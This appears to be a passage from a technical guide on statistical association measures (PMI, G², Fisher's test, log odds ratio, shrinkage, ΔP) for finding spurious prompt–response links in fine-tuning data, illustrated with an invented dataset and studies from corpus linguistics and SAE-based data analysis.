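Linguists call the clustering of words within texts burstiness. A text that mentions a wicket once will probably mention it again, so the second occurrence is less informative than the first. Related rows can cause the same problem even if a table counts each concept once per row. For example, the pipeline in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cuts conversations off at every assistant turn and makes each shortened version a separate prompt. The opening question of a conversation with ten replies can then occur in ten rows.

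Dispersion describes how evenly an item is spread through a corpus. The simplest measure is range, the number of files or other parts of the corpus that contain the item. Gries compares "fast food" with "fast bowler", a cricketing term, in the British National Corpus. The two are almost equally frequent, and "fast bowler" has the stronger association, but "fast food" occurs in more than twice as many files. This fits the intuition that "fast food" is the more useful expression to know.

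Gries also points out that the observations in a 2×2 table of words aren't independent, and that no traditional association measure corrects for this. Switching from NPMI to G² or Fisher's test therefore doesn't solve the problem. The auditor has to change the rows that go into the table or how they are grouped.

### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, computes a short code from each row's instruction and output and removes rows with the same code. Removing exact copies leaves most repetition in place when users change a few words each time. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), removing identical conversations shrank a version of WildChat by only 1.4%, from 837,989 conversations to 826,319. The researchers then removed every conversation whose first message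 contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection.

Near-duplicates can be found by measuring how much two texts overlap. Jaccard similarity divides the number of pieces the texts share by the number of distinct pieces across both, where a piece might be any five consecutive words. MinHash estimates this figure from short fingerprints, so a computer doesn't have to compare every text in full with every other. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) used MinHash with a threshold of 0.9 and removed about 200,000 of roughly 4 million rows.

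The threshold makes a large difference. A prompt of 104 words contains 100 five-word pieces. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 95 of 105 pieces and have a similarity of 0.90. Changing two words that are far enough apart lowers the similarity to 0.82, and changing four lowers it to 0.67. A threshold of 0.9 therefore misses a template with two blanks, while the 0.7 used in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* catches templates with up to three.

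A low threshold can remove too much. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset of image-generation prompts, warns that MinHash may discard prompts with similar wording but different meanings. It instead compares numerical vectors that represent meaning. In the earlier example of 50 refused tax prompts, many might begin "Can I deduct" and differ only in the expense. Reducing them to one row would erase a link that a model could easily learn.

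*Would this change your answer?* keeps at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. That limit is still high for an audit, because a perfect pair in five rows has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸, far below the Bonferroni threshold for the table of SAE latents. A limit of two would keep a single template from passing that threshold on its own.

Duplicates also affect the model. *TuneAhead* (2026), which tries to predict fine-tuning results, notes that duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is and encourage memorization. If the copies will stay in the training data, an auditor needs the original joint count to see how often a pair will appear, and the deduplicated count to judge the evidence for a wider pattern.

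### Counting sources instead of rows

Removing duplicates doesn't help when one person writes many different rows in the same way. An auditor can then list the number of sources next to each joint count, much as linguists report range. A source might be a writer, a user, a template or one of the datasets in a mixture. If all 120 rows with pets and proverbs come from one writer, they are evidence about that writer's habits. If they come from 30 writers, the cause is probably more general, such as the instructions the writers received.

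This requires records of where the rows came from. WildChat stores an encrypted address for each user, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used it to keep each person's conversations together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Other collections may provide only the name of the original dataset.

Resampling sources shows how much a score depends on individual sources. The auditor draws sources at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before, takes all the rows from each, and recalculates the score. Suppose 40 people wrote the invented dataset and one of them wrote every row with both pets and proverbs. About 36% of the resampled datasets will leave out that writer, and so will not contain the link. Resampling single rows would hide this weakness, because the joint count would usually stay between about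 99 and 141. The method is less informative when the sources are few or very unequal in size. Tülu 3, for example, has only 19 source datasets, and the largest supplies 16% of the rows.

### Stratifying by source

Combining sources can create a link that none of them contains. Jiang and colleagues found two examples in the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software, and latents for biography occurred with latents for category labels. The researchers read the rows and found that the first link came from StackExchange discussions and the second from Wikipedia articles.

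Stratifying means making a separate 2×2 table for each source and then combining the results. Suppose that one person wrote 450 rows of the invented dataset, mostly about pets, and ended a third of all replies with a proverb, whatever the topic:

| Source | Pet and proverb | Pet only | Proverb only | Neither | Expected joint count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One writer | 120 | 240 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
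| Everyone else | 0 | 40 | 0 | 9,510 | 0 |
| Whole dataset | 120 | 280 | 30 | 9,570 | 6 |

The whole dataset has 20 times as many joint rows as expected, but each source has exactly the expected number. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the tables:

sum over sources of (both × neither / rows) ÷ sum over sources of (prompt concept only × response concept only / rows)

Here it is 16 / 16 = 1, which means no link, while the ordinary odds ratio for the whole dataset is 137. The accompanying test compares the total joint count with the sum of the expected counts from each source to check whether the link is stronger than expected from shuffling responses within each source.

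The result would be different if this writer had used proverbs only for pets and other people had written the remaining 30. The table for the whole dataset would be the same, but the expected counts would add up to about 96 and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio would be 191. Steps and numbered lists would probably also stay linked, because most writers answer a request for steps with a list.

Stratifying therefore helps to find the cause of a link, but a combined odds ratio of 1 doesn't make the link harmless. The model trains on the rows without their source labels, and Murray and colleagues trace odd behaviour to separately made blocks of training data. Whether this writer used proverbs everywhere or only for pets, 30% of the replies to pet prompts end with one, compared with 0.3% of the other replies. Fixing the first case means editing all 450 rows, while fixing the second means editing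 only the replies about pets.

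## Measuring strength and evidence separately

PMI puts falconry and Esperanto first because it ignores how many rows support a link, and G² puts steps and numbered lists first because it rises with frequency. Gries recommends that linguists stop looking for one score that balances strength and evidence. His 2022 paper plots each word pair by its joint count and log odds ratio. Among the nouns that follow "fast", "track" and "cars" are close together on the plot, although their G² scores are quite different (667 and 599). "Roads" and "sealynx", which have nearly the same G², are far apart.

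Gries (2026), in *Tupleization*, adds a third number for dispersion, or how widely a word is spread across a corpus. "Enormous" and "staining" each occur 37 times in the million-word Brown Corpus, but "enormous" appears in 36 parts of the corpus and "staining" in only one. He also wants numbers that can vary independently, like a person's assets, debts and income, rather than numbers that repeat the same information, like assets stated in euros, dollars and pounds. An auditor of fine-tuning data could list the joint count, the log odds ratio and the number of sources for each pair.

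### The log odds ratio

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. When a prompt mentions a pet, the odds of a proverb are 120 to 280, or 0.43. For other prompts, they are 30 to 9,570, or 0.0031. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 137, and its natural logarithm is 4.92. In general,

log odds ratio = ln [ (both concepts × neither) / (prompt concept only × response concept only) ]

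A value of 0 means independence, and a negative value means that the concepts occur together less often than chance would give.

The formula fails if a cell is zero, and for falconry and Esperanto it divides by zero. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each cell of such a table. Gries adds 0.5 in every table, which treats all pairs alike and hardly changes the scores of pairs with large counts. Falconry and Esperanto then score 11.51, pets and proverbs 4.90, and steps and numbered lists 1.39.

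Adding 0.5 to each cell gives a misleading result for the cheerful persona, which appears in every reply. Its odds ratio is zero divided by zero, and the correction turns that into a log odds ratio of −3.18, which wrongly suggests that pet prompts make cheerfulness less likely. This happens because the 0.5 added to the count of non-cheerful replies is a larger share of the 400 pet prompts than of the 9,600 others. A concept that occurs in every row has no meaningful odds ratio, so an auditor should leave it out of the ranking and list it separately.

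Gries checked that the log odds ratio doesn't depend on frequency by comparing it with a measure he designed for that purpose. Like his adjustment of PMI, it places each pair within the range that the two words' frequencies allow. "Growth" follows 243 of the 2,706 uses of "rapid" and could have followed all of them, so "rapid growth" scores 243 / 2,706 = 0.090. "Spread" follows "rapid" 16 times and occurs only 1,690 times in all, so "rapid spread" scores 16 / 1,690 = 0.009. For the nouns after "fast", this measure agreed almost perfectly with the log odds ratio and hardly varied with the joint count. Gries therefore recommends the log odds ratio, which is simpler and better known.

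Like PMI, the log odds ratio still gives very high scores to coincidences. If two concepts occur in four rows each and appear together in just one, the pair scores 7.11, well above the score for pets and proverbs. Sorting by strength alone therefore fills the top of the list with rare pairs, whichever measure an auditor uses.

### Sorting by a lower confidence bound

An auditor can instead sort by the weakest link that is still compatible with the data. This requires the standard error of the log odds ratio, which estimates how far it would typically vary by chance:

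standard error = √ [ sum over all four cells of (1 / count) ]

The smallest cells contribute the most to the standard error. With 0.5 added to each cell, the standard error is 0.21 for the pair pets and proverbs, and 2.10 for the pair falconry and Esperanto.

Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the log odds ratio gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. With 3.8 billion pairs of latents, the Bonferroni correction raises the 1.96 to about 6.7. The table also includes the earlier example in which all 50 tax prompts and 950 other prompts receive refusals.

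| Pair | Log odds ratio | Lower bound at 95% | Corrected lower bound | Corrected lower bound, exact method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-off pair | 11.51 | 7.4 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| Artifact pair | 4.90 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Genre pair | 1.39 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Tax prompts and refusals | 6.86 | 4.1 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

At 95%, falconry and Esperanto still rank first. Even the two concepts that share one of their four rows have a lower bound of 4.9, which ranks them above pets and proverbs. At the corrected level, pets and proverbs rank first, because they rank above falconry and Esperanto once the multiple passes 3.5. Correcting for only a couple of hundred pairs is enough to pass that value.

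These bounds assume that the log odds ratio is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when a cell contains two rows or none. After the 0.5 correction, an empty cell adds 2 to the sum under the square root, however many rows the other cells contain. The bound for the tax refusals therefore falls to −2.7, which suggests that chance could explain them, although their exact p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹. Perfect pairs have two empty cells, so they are penalized even more. A perfect pair would have to occur in about 570 rows to outrank pets and proverbs.

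An exact bound avoids this problem. It counts possible tables as Fisher's test does, but finds the odds ratio at which a joint count at least this large would be just improbable enough to reach the chosen threshold. The bound is above zero whenever the pair passes the one-sided test at that threshold. It barely changes the scores of pets and proverbs or of steps and numbered lists, lowers falconry and Esperanto to −3.7, and raises the tax refusals to 2.7. Pets and proverbs now rank first, followed by the tax refusals and then steps and numbered lists, which is close to the order an auditor needs. The bound still assumes that each row is separate evidence, so an auditor has to deal with copied rows first.

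### Shrinkage

Another approach, called shrinkage, is to pull estimates towards a value chosen in advance, and to pull harder when there is less data. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, recommend it for finding the words that distinguish two groups of speakers. Their example compares what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000.

Monroe and colleagues first show why simpler methods work poorly. Subtracting each word's share of one party's speech from its share of the other's shows that Democrats talked more about women and Republicans more about babies. But "to", "my" and "and" are also among the top Democratic words, and "the" leads the Republican list. Many researchers would delete such function words. Monroe and colleagues object that this would also delete "her", which almost certainly has political content in a debate about abortion,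 and would move "Senate" up the list just because it is common. In their view, function words dominate because they are frequent, so the solution has to account for frequency. Shrinkage also prevents the infinite estimates that empty cells produce.

A simple version for a table of concepts assumes that log odds ratios are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of *s*:

shrunken log odds ratio = log odds ratio × *s*² / (*s*² + standard error²)

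With *s* = 1, falconry and Esperanto drop from 11.51 to 2.1, while pets and proverbs drop only from 4.90 to 4.7 and now rank first. The tax refusals score 2.3, and steps and numbered lists stay at 1.4.

The order depends on *s*. With *s* = 2, falconry and Esperanto lead again, at 5.5 against 4.8. With *s* = 0.1, steps and numbered lists move ahead of pets and proverbs. Estimating *s* from the data is difficult because nearly all possible pairs are unrelated, which suggests a small value, but the few real links can be very strong. An auditor who uses shrinkage should try several values of *s* and see which pairs stay near the top.

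To rank links by strength, an auditor should sort by the shrunken estimate rather than by its z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The text-analysis library topica, which implements the method of Monroe and colleagues, sorts words by z-score. Its guide, *Distinguishing words*, correctly notes that this stops rare words from dominating, but a z-score measures evidence and so favours frequent links. In the invented dataset, dividing each log odds ratio by its standard error gives 30 for steps and numbered lists, 23 for pets and proverbs, and 5 for falconry and Esperanto, which is the same order as G².

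### From prompt to response

PMI, NPMI, G², Fisher's p-value and the log odds ratio all stay the same when the two concepts swap places. They therefore don't capture the direction of an association, which matters for fine-tuning data because training teaches a model to produce responses to prompts and not the reverse.

Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, raises the same objection about words. "In spite" almost guarantees that "of" comes next, but "of" says very little about whether "in spite" came before it. "Of course" has a G² of 36,694 in the spoken part of the British National Corpus, yet only about 3% of the uses of "of" come before "course". He recommends ΔP, a measure from research on how people and animals learn associations:

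ΔP = p(outcome | cue) − p(outcome | no cue)

Each pair has two ΔP values, one for each direction. Gries calculated both for 262 two-word units, such as "of course", and in 68 of them the two values differed by at least 0.5.

In fine-tuning data, the prompt concept is the cue and the response concept is the outcome. Replies to pet prompts end with a proverb 30% of the time, and other replies do so 0.3% of the time, so ΔP is 0.30.

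| Pair | ΔP from prompt to response | ΔP from response to prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-off pair | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artifact pair | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Genre pair | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 50 tax prompts, 1,000 refusals | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 tax prompts, 50 refusals | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The last two rows are the tax example and its reversed version. Their exact p-values are equal and both have a log odds ratio of 6.86, but their ΔP values are clearly different.

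For the cheerful persona, ΔP from prompt to response is 0. ΔP in the other direction is undefined, because no reply lacks cheerfulness.

Because ΔP measures a difference in percentage points, it gives nearly the same value to pets and proverbs as to steps and numbered lists. Yet proverbs are 20 times as common with pets as expected by chance, while lists are only 1.6 times as common with requests for steps. ΔP also makes a link to a rare response look negligible. If an insult appears in 2% of replies to one kind of prompt and 0.1% of all others, ΔP is only 0.019. It is therefore safer to show the two percentages, rather than their difference, beside the log odds ratio. ΔP also doesn't account for the amount of data, so falconry and Esperanto have the highest possible value.

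### Plotting strength against frequency

In 2021, Gardner and colleagues plotted strength against frequency for the words in SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels. The horizontal axis shows how often each word occurs, and the vertical axis shows how often it comes with a particular label. A curve marks the level at which their Bonferroni-corrected test becomes significant.

The three labels are equally common, so ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by height on the plot, and a PMI threshold is a horizontal line. The significance curve falls as words become more frequent, so the test found many words that a PMI ranking misses.

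Gardner and colleagues then tested whether trained models had learned these links. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, among words that occurred at least 20 times. They gave the model one word at a time and left the other sentence empty. The SNLI model assigned the matching label a higher probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points for a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset with about a hundredth as much data.

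This is evidence that models pick up links with single words, though the researchers acknowledge that single words are an unnatural input. The comparison also can't separate strength from frequency, because z combines them.

In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on about 5,000 statements of common-sense knowledge, only about a fifth of which experts had judged plausible. Because the labels were unbalanced, they compared a label's share among statements containing each word with its share of the whole dataset. An audit of fine-tuning data needs the same change. Fang, Do and colleagues also ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. Gardner and colleagues had presented their test as a way to avoid such arbitrary cut-offs, but the z-statistic relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for rare words. Fisher's exact test doesn't use this approximation,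 so it doesn't need a cut-off for that reason.

### Is every link with a single word spurious?

Gardner and colleagues went further and argued that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole review. Gardner and colleagues therefore want datasets in which no single word gives any information about the label.

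Datasets without spurious correlations are hard to collect because biased rejection of examples can create them. Suppose that a word is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but data collectors reject a share *r* of the negative reviews that contain it. Positive reviews then make up 1 / (2 − *r*) of the remaining reviews with the word, which is two-thirds when *r* is a half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

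In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a toy grammar that generates sentences by simple probabilistic rules, and found that correlation and causal influence can each occur without the other. An actor's name might correlate with negative reviews because the actor appears mostly in bad films, even though changing the name would never change the label. If "not good" and "not bad" are equally common in reviews, "not" may show no correlation with sentiment, although deleting it would reverse the meaning. Because nearly every word correlates with the label at least slightly, Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the subject to pick out the correlations that threaten a model's reliability.

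*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no effect on the label in any context from features that affect the label but don't determine it on their own. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Teaching a model to ignore these features would be a mistake, since the right answer sometimes depends on them.

This distinction is more useful for an audit than treating all such links as spurious. Changing "my dog" to "my car" in a question gives no reason to drop a proverb from the reply, so the link between pets and proverbs looks like an artifact. Changing a request for steps into a request for a poem does give a reason to drop the numbered list. The two pairs need different treatment, but an auditor can't tell this from their counts, log odds ratios or p-values.

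### A test to filter, an effect size to sort

Two studies from 2026 require each link to pass a significance test and meet a minimum effect size. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for SAE latents that respond to good or bad writing. They had two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, judge 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated. For each latent, they compared the share of highly rated summaries among those that activated it with the share among all summaries.

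A plain difference between two shares can mislead, because a share near 0% or 100% varies less by chance than one near 50%. The researchers therefore used Cohen's *h*, which stretches the ends of the scale:

*h* = 2 × (arcsin √*p* − arcsin √*q*)

Here *p* is the share among summaries that activate the latent, and *q* is the share among all summaries. A rise from 1% to 5% gives an *h* of 0.25, while a rise from 50% to 54% gives only 0.08. Latents were kept if *h* was above 0.2 or below −0.2 and Fisher's exact test was significant at the 5% level.

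They chose this rule after comparing five methods: the signed difference between the shares, the absolute difference, the ratio, Cohen's *h* and a Bayesian method. They tried each except the Bayesian method with both Fisher's test and a confidence interval, and report that Cohen's *h* with Fisher's test separated good summaries from bad ones best. One of their examples shows why the test is necessary. If half of all summaries have high ratings and a latent activates on five summaries, all highly rated, *h* is 1.57, which is very large. But the exact p-value is 0.0625, so the rule excludes the latent.

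For each of the four qualities that the experts rated, such as coherence, the rule selected between 42 and 87 latents. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, it selected only 2 to 6 on average. They didn't correct for multiple tests, which did little harm because only 132 to 213 latents were active for each quality. But in a table of 3.8 billion pairs, a 5% threshold could produce up to 190 million false positives.

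The same rule works fairly well on the invented dataset if an auditor adds the Bonferroni correction. *h* is 3.11 for falconry and Esperanto, 2.50 for the tax refusals, 0.91 for pets and proverbs, and 0.36 for steps and numbered lists. The corrected test removes falconry and Esperanto, which leaves the two suspicious links ahead of the ordinary one. But a perfect pair in three rows would barely pass the test and then rank first. The exact lower bound handles this case better because it is only about 0.3 for such a pair.

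Cohen's *h* also depends on how common the outcome is. Experts rated 91% of the summaries high for fluency, so a latent that responded only to those summaries could reach an *h* of at most 0.62, while one that responded only to the less fluent summaries could reach −2.52. A fixed threshold therefore makes it easier to find signs of bad writing than signs of good writing. In fine-tuning data, the maximum *h* is likewise low for a response concept that occurs in most rows.

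*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to stories by 23 language models. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the model generated the rest. The researchers collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages, used three language models to record 19 attributes of each character, and looked for attributes that occurred together more often than expected by chance.

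The search had two stages. The first tested whole attributes against each other, for example whether a character's job depended on gender at all. It used Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and required a minimum Cramér's V, which rescales chi-squared to run from 0 to 1 so that it doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. V tends to be too high in small samples, so the search used a corrected version. The second stage tested particular combinations, such as women and administrative work, and kept those that passed a one-sided Fisher's test and occurred at least twice as often as expected (a PMI of at least 1).

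For these combinations they replaced Benjamini–Hochberg with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another. The tests in a fine-tuning table also overlap, since each prompt concept appears in thousands of pairs. Using Benjamini–Yekutieli there would make the thresholds about 23 times stricter for 3.8 billion pairs, but the pair of pets and proverbs would still pass easily.

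The effect-size thresholds need more care. Requiring pairs to occur together at least twice as often as expected would remove steps and numbered lists, which do so 1.6 times as often, and keep pets and proverbs. But the study's minimum Cramér's V for a two-by-two table is 0.3, which would exclude the tax refusals, whose V is only 0.21. V is symmetric, so the 950 refusals on other subjects lower it.

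The procedure found 1,580 distinct associations. The researchers asked 247 people in Britain to rate them, rather than deciding themselves which ones were harmful stereotypes. The panel rated about 15% of the associations as harmful. It saw little harm in the link between old age and retirement, but judged the link between non-binary characters and creative jobs, which all 23 models produced, to be harmful.

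## How the measures do when the right answers are known

Linguists test association measures by ranking word pairs and counting how many of the top pairs people have marked as collocations. Evert and Krenn's *Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures* (2001) criticised the usual version of this test, in which researchers checked the top 50 or 100 pairs for each measure. Results from such a short list may be due to chance, and they don't show how many collocations the list missed. Evert and Krenn therefore had people judge every candidate pair that occurred often enough to rank.

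### German word pairs

Evert and Krenn's first set contained adjective–noun pairs from German law texts. Two people marked typical combinations such as "üble Nachrede" (slander), and a pair counted as a collocation if either person marked it. The second set contained triples of a preposition, a noun and a verb, such as "zur Verfügung stellen" (make available), from eight million words of a newspaper. After dropping pairs that occurred once and triples that occurred once or twice, they had 4,652 pairs, of which 737 (15.8%) were collocations, and 14,654 triples, of which 939 (6.4%) were collocations.

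They ranked both sets by PMI, G², chi-squared, the raw joint count and the t-score. The t-score is the joint count minus the expected count, divided by the square root of the joint count. In the invented dataset, it is 16 for steps and numbered lists, 10 for pets and proverbs, and 1.4 for falconry and Esperanto. G² ranks the three pairs in the same order.

| Measure | Collocations in the top 100 adjective–noun pairs | Collocations in the top 500 |
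|---|---:|---:|
| G² | 65% | 42.8% |
| t-score | 57% | 42.0% |
| Joint count | 51% | 41.2% |
| Chi-squared | 36% | 34.0% |
| PMI | 23% | 23.0% |

PMI did only slightly better than picking pairs at random, and sorting by the joint count found more than twice as many collocations in the top 100. On the triples, the t-score did best overall, and the joint count did at least as well as G². The top fifth of the t-score list contained over 60% of the marked triples.

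PMI did not catch up when Evert and Krenn ranked only the frequent candidates. They had expected it to, because its inflation of rare pairs seemed an obvious explanation for its poor results. They concluded that frequent candidates were much more likely to be collocations in the first place, which helps any measure that ranks frequent pairs near the top. Among 10,165 rare triples, PMI, G², chi-squared and the t-score all did about as well as random selection, and the joint count did worse.

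Evert and Krenn also checked what their minimum counts had removed. Of the 6,435 adjective pairs that occurred once, they examined 965 and found 31 collocations. Of the 279,880 triples that occurred once or twice, they examined 983 and found six. At that rate, the discarded triples would contain about 1,700 collocations, with an upper limit of 4,200 at 99% confidence. The triples they kept contained 939. A minimum count can therefore discard more real links than it keeps, but a reader would have to go through about 160 of the discarded triples for each collocation found.

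### Czech and Swedish word pairs

Pecina and Schlesinger (2006), in *Combining Association Measures for Collocation Extraction*, reached almost the opposite ranking. They tested 82 formulas on pairs of grammatically connected words from 1.5 million words of Czech. They kept only pairs that occurred more than five times and had a suitable grammatical pattern, which reduced 635,952 different pairs to 12,232.

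Three linguists judged these candidates independently. A pair counted as a collocation only if all three accepted it, and they all accepted 2,557 pairs (20.9%). Their agreement was modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.52 and 0.58 for whether a pair was a collocation and between 0.29 and 0.49 for which type it was.

Pecina and Schlesinger scored each ranking by its average precision. At each true collocation in the list, they calculated the share of entries up to that point that were true collocations, then averaged those shares. They left out the two ends of the list, where the shares are unstable. A random order would score 20.9%.

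The best of the 82 formulas scored 66.5%. It compares the words that surround a pair with the words that surround each of its members, so it needs more data than a 2×2 table contains. Sixteen other formulas did nearly as well, including PMI, chi-squared and the odds ratio. G² and Fisher's exact test ranked slightly below the middle, the t-score was near the bottom, and the joint count was third from last.

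The log odds ratio minus 3.29 standard errors scored 65.7%, one of the best results among formulas that use only the table. It is a lower confidence bound, like the ones an auditor could use to sort concepts. Subtracting 3.29 standard errors would still rank falconry and Esperanto just ahead of pets and proverbs, but the Czech data had no pairs that rare, since every candidate occurred at least six times.

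A minimum count doesn't fully explain why PMI did so much better on the Czech data, because PMI had also done badly on the frequent German pairs. The joint count results suggest another reason. Sorting pairs by joint count worked well on the German data but was almost useless on the Czech data, so favouring frequent pairs helped a measure in the German test and hurt it in the Czech one.

In *Lexical association measures and collocation extraction*, Pecina (2009) extended the comparison to three sets of Czech candidates. Pecina also ran the 82 formulas on 17,027 Swedish verb-noun combinations to find expressions like "get help". On the Swedish data, the measures that favour frequency did well again. The joint count was among the ten best formulas, and the t-score was in the top three, with an average precision of 18.7% compared with 7.6% for random ordering. Chi-squared was third from last.

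*Association measures for collocation extraction* (2024) compared sixteen measures on a large corpus, using online dictionaries instead of human judges. It also used pooling, a technique from search engine testing in which researchers check only the merged top results from every method. The measures fell into two groups. PMI, the z-score and the Dice coefficient (twice the joint count divided by the sum of the two marginal counts) were better at finding rare collocations in fairly short lists. The t-score, local mutual information and G² were better at finding frequent collocations, and most of them overtook the first group as the lists grew longer.

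PMI's advantage on short lists conflicts with the German results, where it did badly even in the top 100. PMI and its relatives also favoured pairs of nouns, while G² and its relatives found a wider range of grammatical structures. An overall score can hide such differences, and the best measure depends partly on which kinds of expression one hopes to find.

### Why a good collocation finder may be a poor artifact finder

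Linguists' answer keys mostly leave out what an auditor is looking for. A dictionary lists expressions people already know, and annotators mark combinations that seem typical to them. By that standard, the link between steps and numbered lists would be a correct answer, but the link between pets and proverbs probably wouldn't. G² would get credit for the same ranking that makes it inconvenient in an audit. Frequent pairs were also more often collocations in the German data, whereas the most frequent strong links in fine-tuning data are usually part of the task.

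The candidate lists also differ greatly in the share of candidates that are real. Between 6% and 21% of the German and Czech candidates were real collocations, partly because the researchers had already removed ungrammatical or rare combinations. A table of SAE latents has billions of possible pairs and perhaps a handful of artifacts. In the top 100 German adjective pairs, G² improved the odds of finding a collocation about tenfold compared with random selection. If one pair of latents in 10,000 were an artifact, the same improvement would still yield only about one artifact per 1,000 top-ranked pairs.

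A measure scores well on average precision if it ranks thousands of collocations fairly high, which suits someone compiling a dictionary. An auditor might read only the top 200 pairs, so a measure that ranks one serious artifact tenth is more useful than one that ranks it 5,000th but sorts the ordinary links well.

### Correlations planted among 1,000 texts

Jiang and colleagues ran a test much closer to an audit. They hid correlations in a collection of texts and checked whether NPMI, calculated over pairs of SAE latents, would reveal them. To 990 texts from the Pile they added ten texts that a language model had written to contain the planted correlations:

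- Croatian text with many emojis
- discussions of baseball rules in slang
- conservative economic opinions in an academic tone, which link economics both with academic style and with conservatism

The search calculates NPMI for the pairs of latents, then converts the two labels in each pair into vectors and measures how similar their meanings are. It keeps pairs with high NPMI and low similarity, because there is usually no obvious reason for concepts with unrelated meanings to occur together. This filter removes pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

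The planted correlations were among the pairs that remained. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the same texts in ten different orders and asked each time for up to ten correlations. The model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

In a larger test with 10,000 texts, between 0.1% and 1% of the texts were planted, and the search kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.8 and a similarity below 0.2. It again recovered the correlations, and relevant pairs made up a larger share of the results when there were more planted texts. The language model read the collection in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows how many of the ten batches led it to each correlation:

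| Planted correlation | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favors the SAE counts, which covered all 10,000 texts, while the language model was given only about two planted texts per batch at the lowest rate. The researchers also mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, and current models may do better.

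The standard for success was also generous. A pair counted as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords, so a latent for Russian counted towards Croatian and one for any sport counted towards baseball. A relevant pair had to pass the thresholds but didn't have to rank near the top. An auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to pick it out from everything else that passed.

These planted links are easier to find than many real artifacts. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 texts, Croatian occurs only in ten planted texts, all of which contain emojis. The pair's NPMI exceeds 0.8 only if emojis occur in at most 39 texts in total. Pets and proverbs, with an NPMI of 0.68, would fall short of 0.8.

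Jiang and colleagues did not run G² or Fisher's exact test, so their results don't show that NPMI is the best measure for this job. If two concepts occur together in ten of 10,000 texts and neither occurs in any other text, the pair has a G² of 158 and an exact p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, far below the Bonferroni threshold for billions of pairs. Fisher's test would therefore have detected such a link too. The measures would differ in how many other pairs they ranked above it, and G² would probably rank many ordinary links higher.

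An auditor can compare the measures by planting a few artifacts in a copy of the dataset and checking where each measure ranks them. Some of the planted links should be unreliable, such as a proverb that follows only three in ten prompts about pets, because most measures easily detect perfect links.

### Why the study used NPMI

Jiang and colleagues considered one alternative to NPMI, conditional occurrence, which is the share of texts with one latent that also contain the other. They calculated it in both directions and kept the larger value. It is easier to interpret than NPMI and can reveal a one-way link, but it doesn't correct for how common each latent is. Among a million pairs sampled from the Pile, more had a high conditional occurrence than a high NPMI, which made it harder to choose a threshold.

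The invented dataset shows what this choice gains and loses:

| Pair | Conditional occurrence | NPMI | NPMI above 0.6? | NPMI above 0.8? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| One-off pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Artifact pair | 0.80 | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| Genre pair | 0.63 | 0.28 | No | No |
| Constant feature | 1.00 | 0.00 | No | No |
| 50 tax prompts, 1,000 refusals | 1.00 | 0.43 | No | No |

Every pet prompt gets a cheerful reply, so that pair has the highest possible conditional occurrence, as would any other prompt concept paired with cheerfulness. This is why the measure produces so many high scores. But conditional occurrence also gives the highest score to the tax refusals, which score below both thresholds on NPMI. The researchers chose NPMI because its scores were easier to separate, and they don't report whether conditional occurrence would have recovered the planted correlations.

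Neither threshold removes falconry and Esperanto, so the method also needs a minimum count. In a separate case study of how OpenAI's models have changed, the researchers considered only latents active in more than 1% of texts and pairs with an NPMI above 0.5. In a dataset of 10,000 rows, such a pair must share at least 22 rows. This rule would keep pets and proverbs but remove falconry and Esperanto. It would also remove the tax refusals, since only 50 prompts mention tax, and could have removed the Croatian texts from the larger planted test.

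### Internet comments and the Pile

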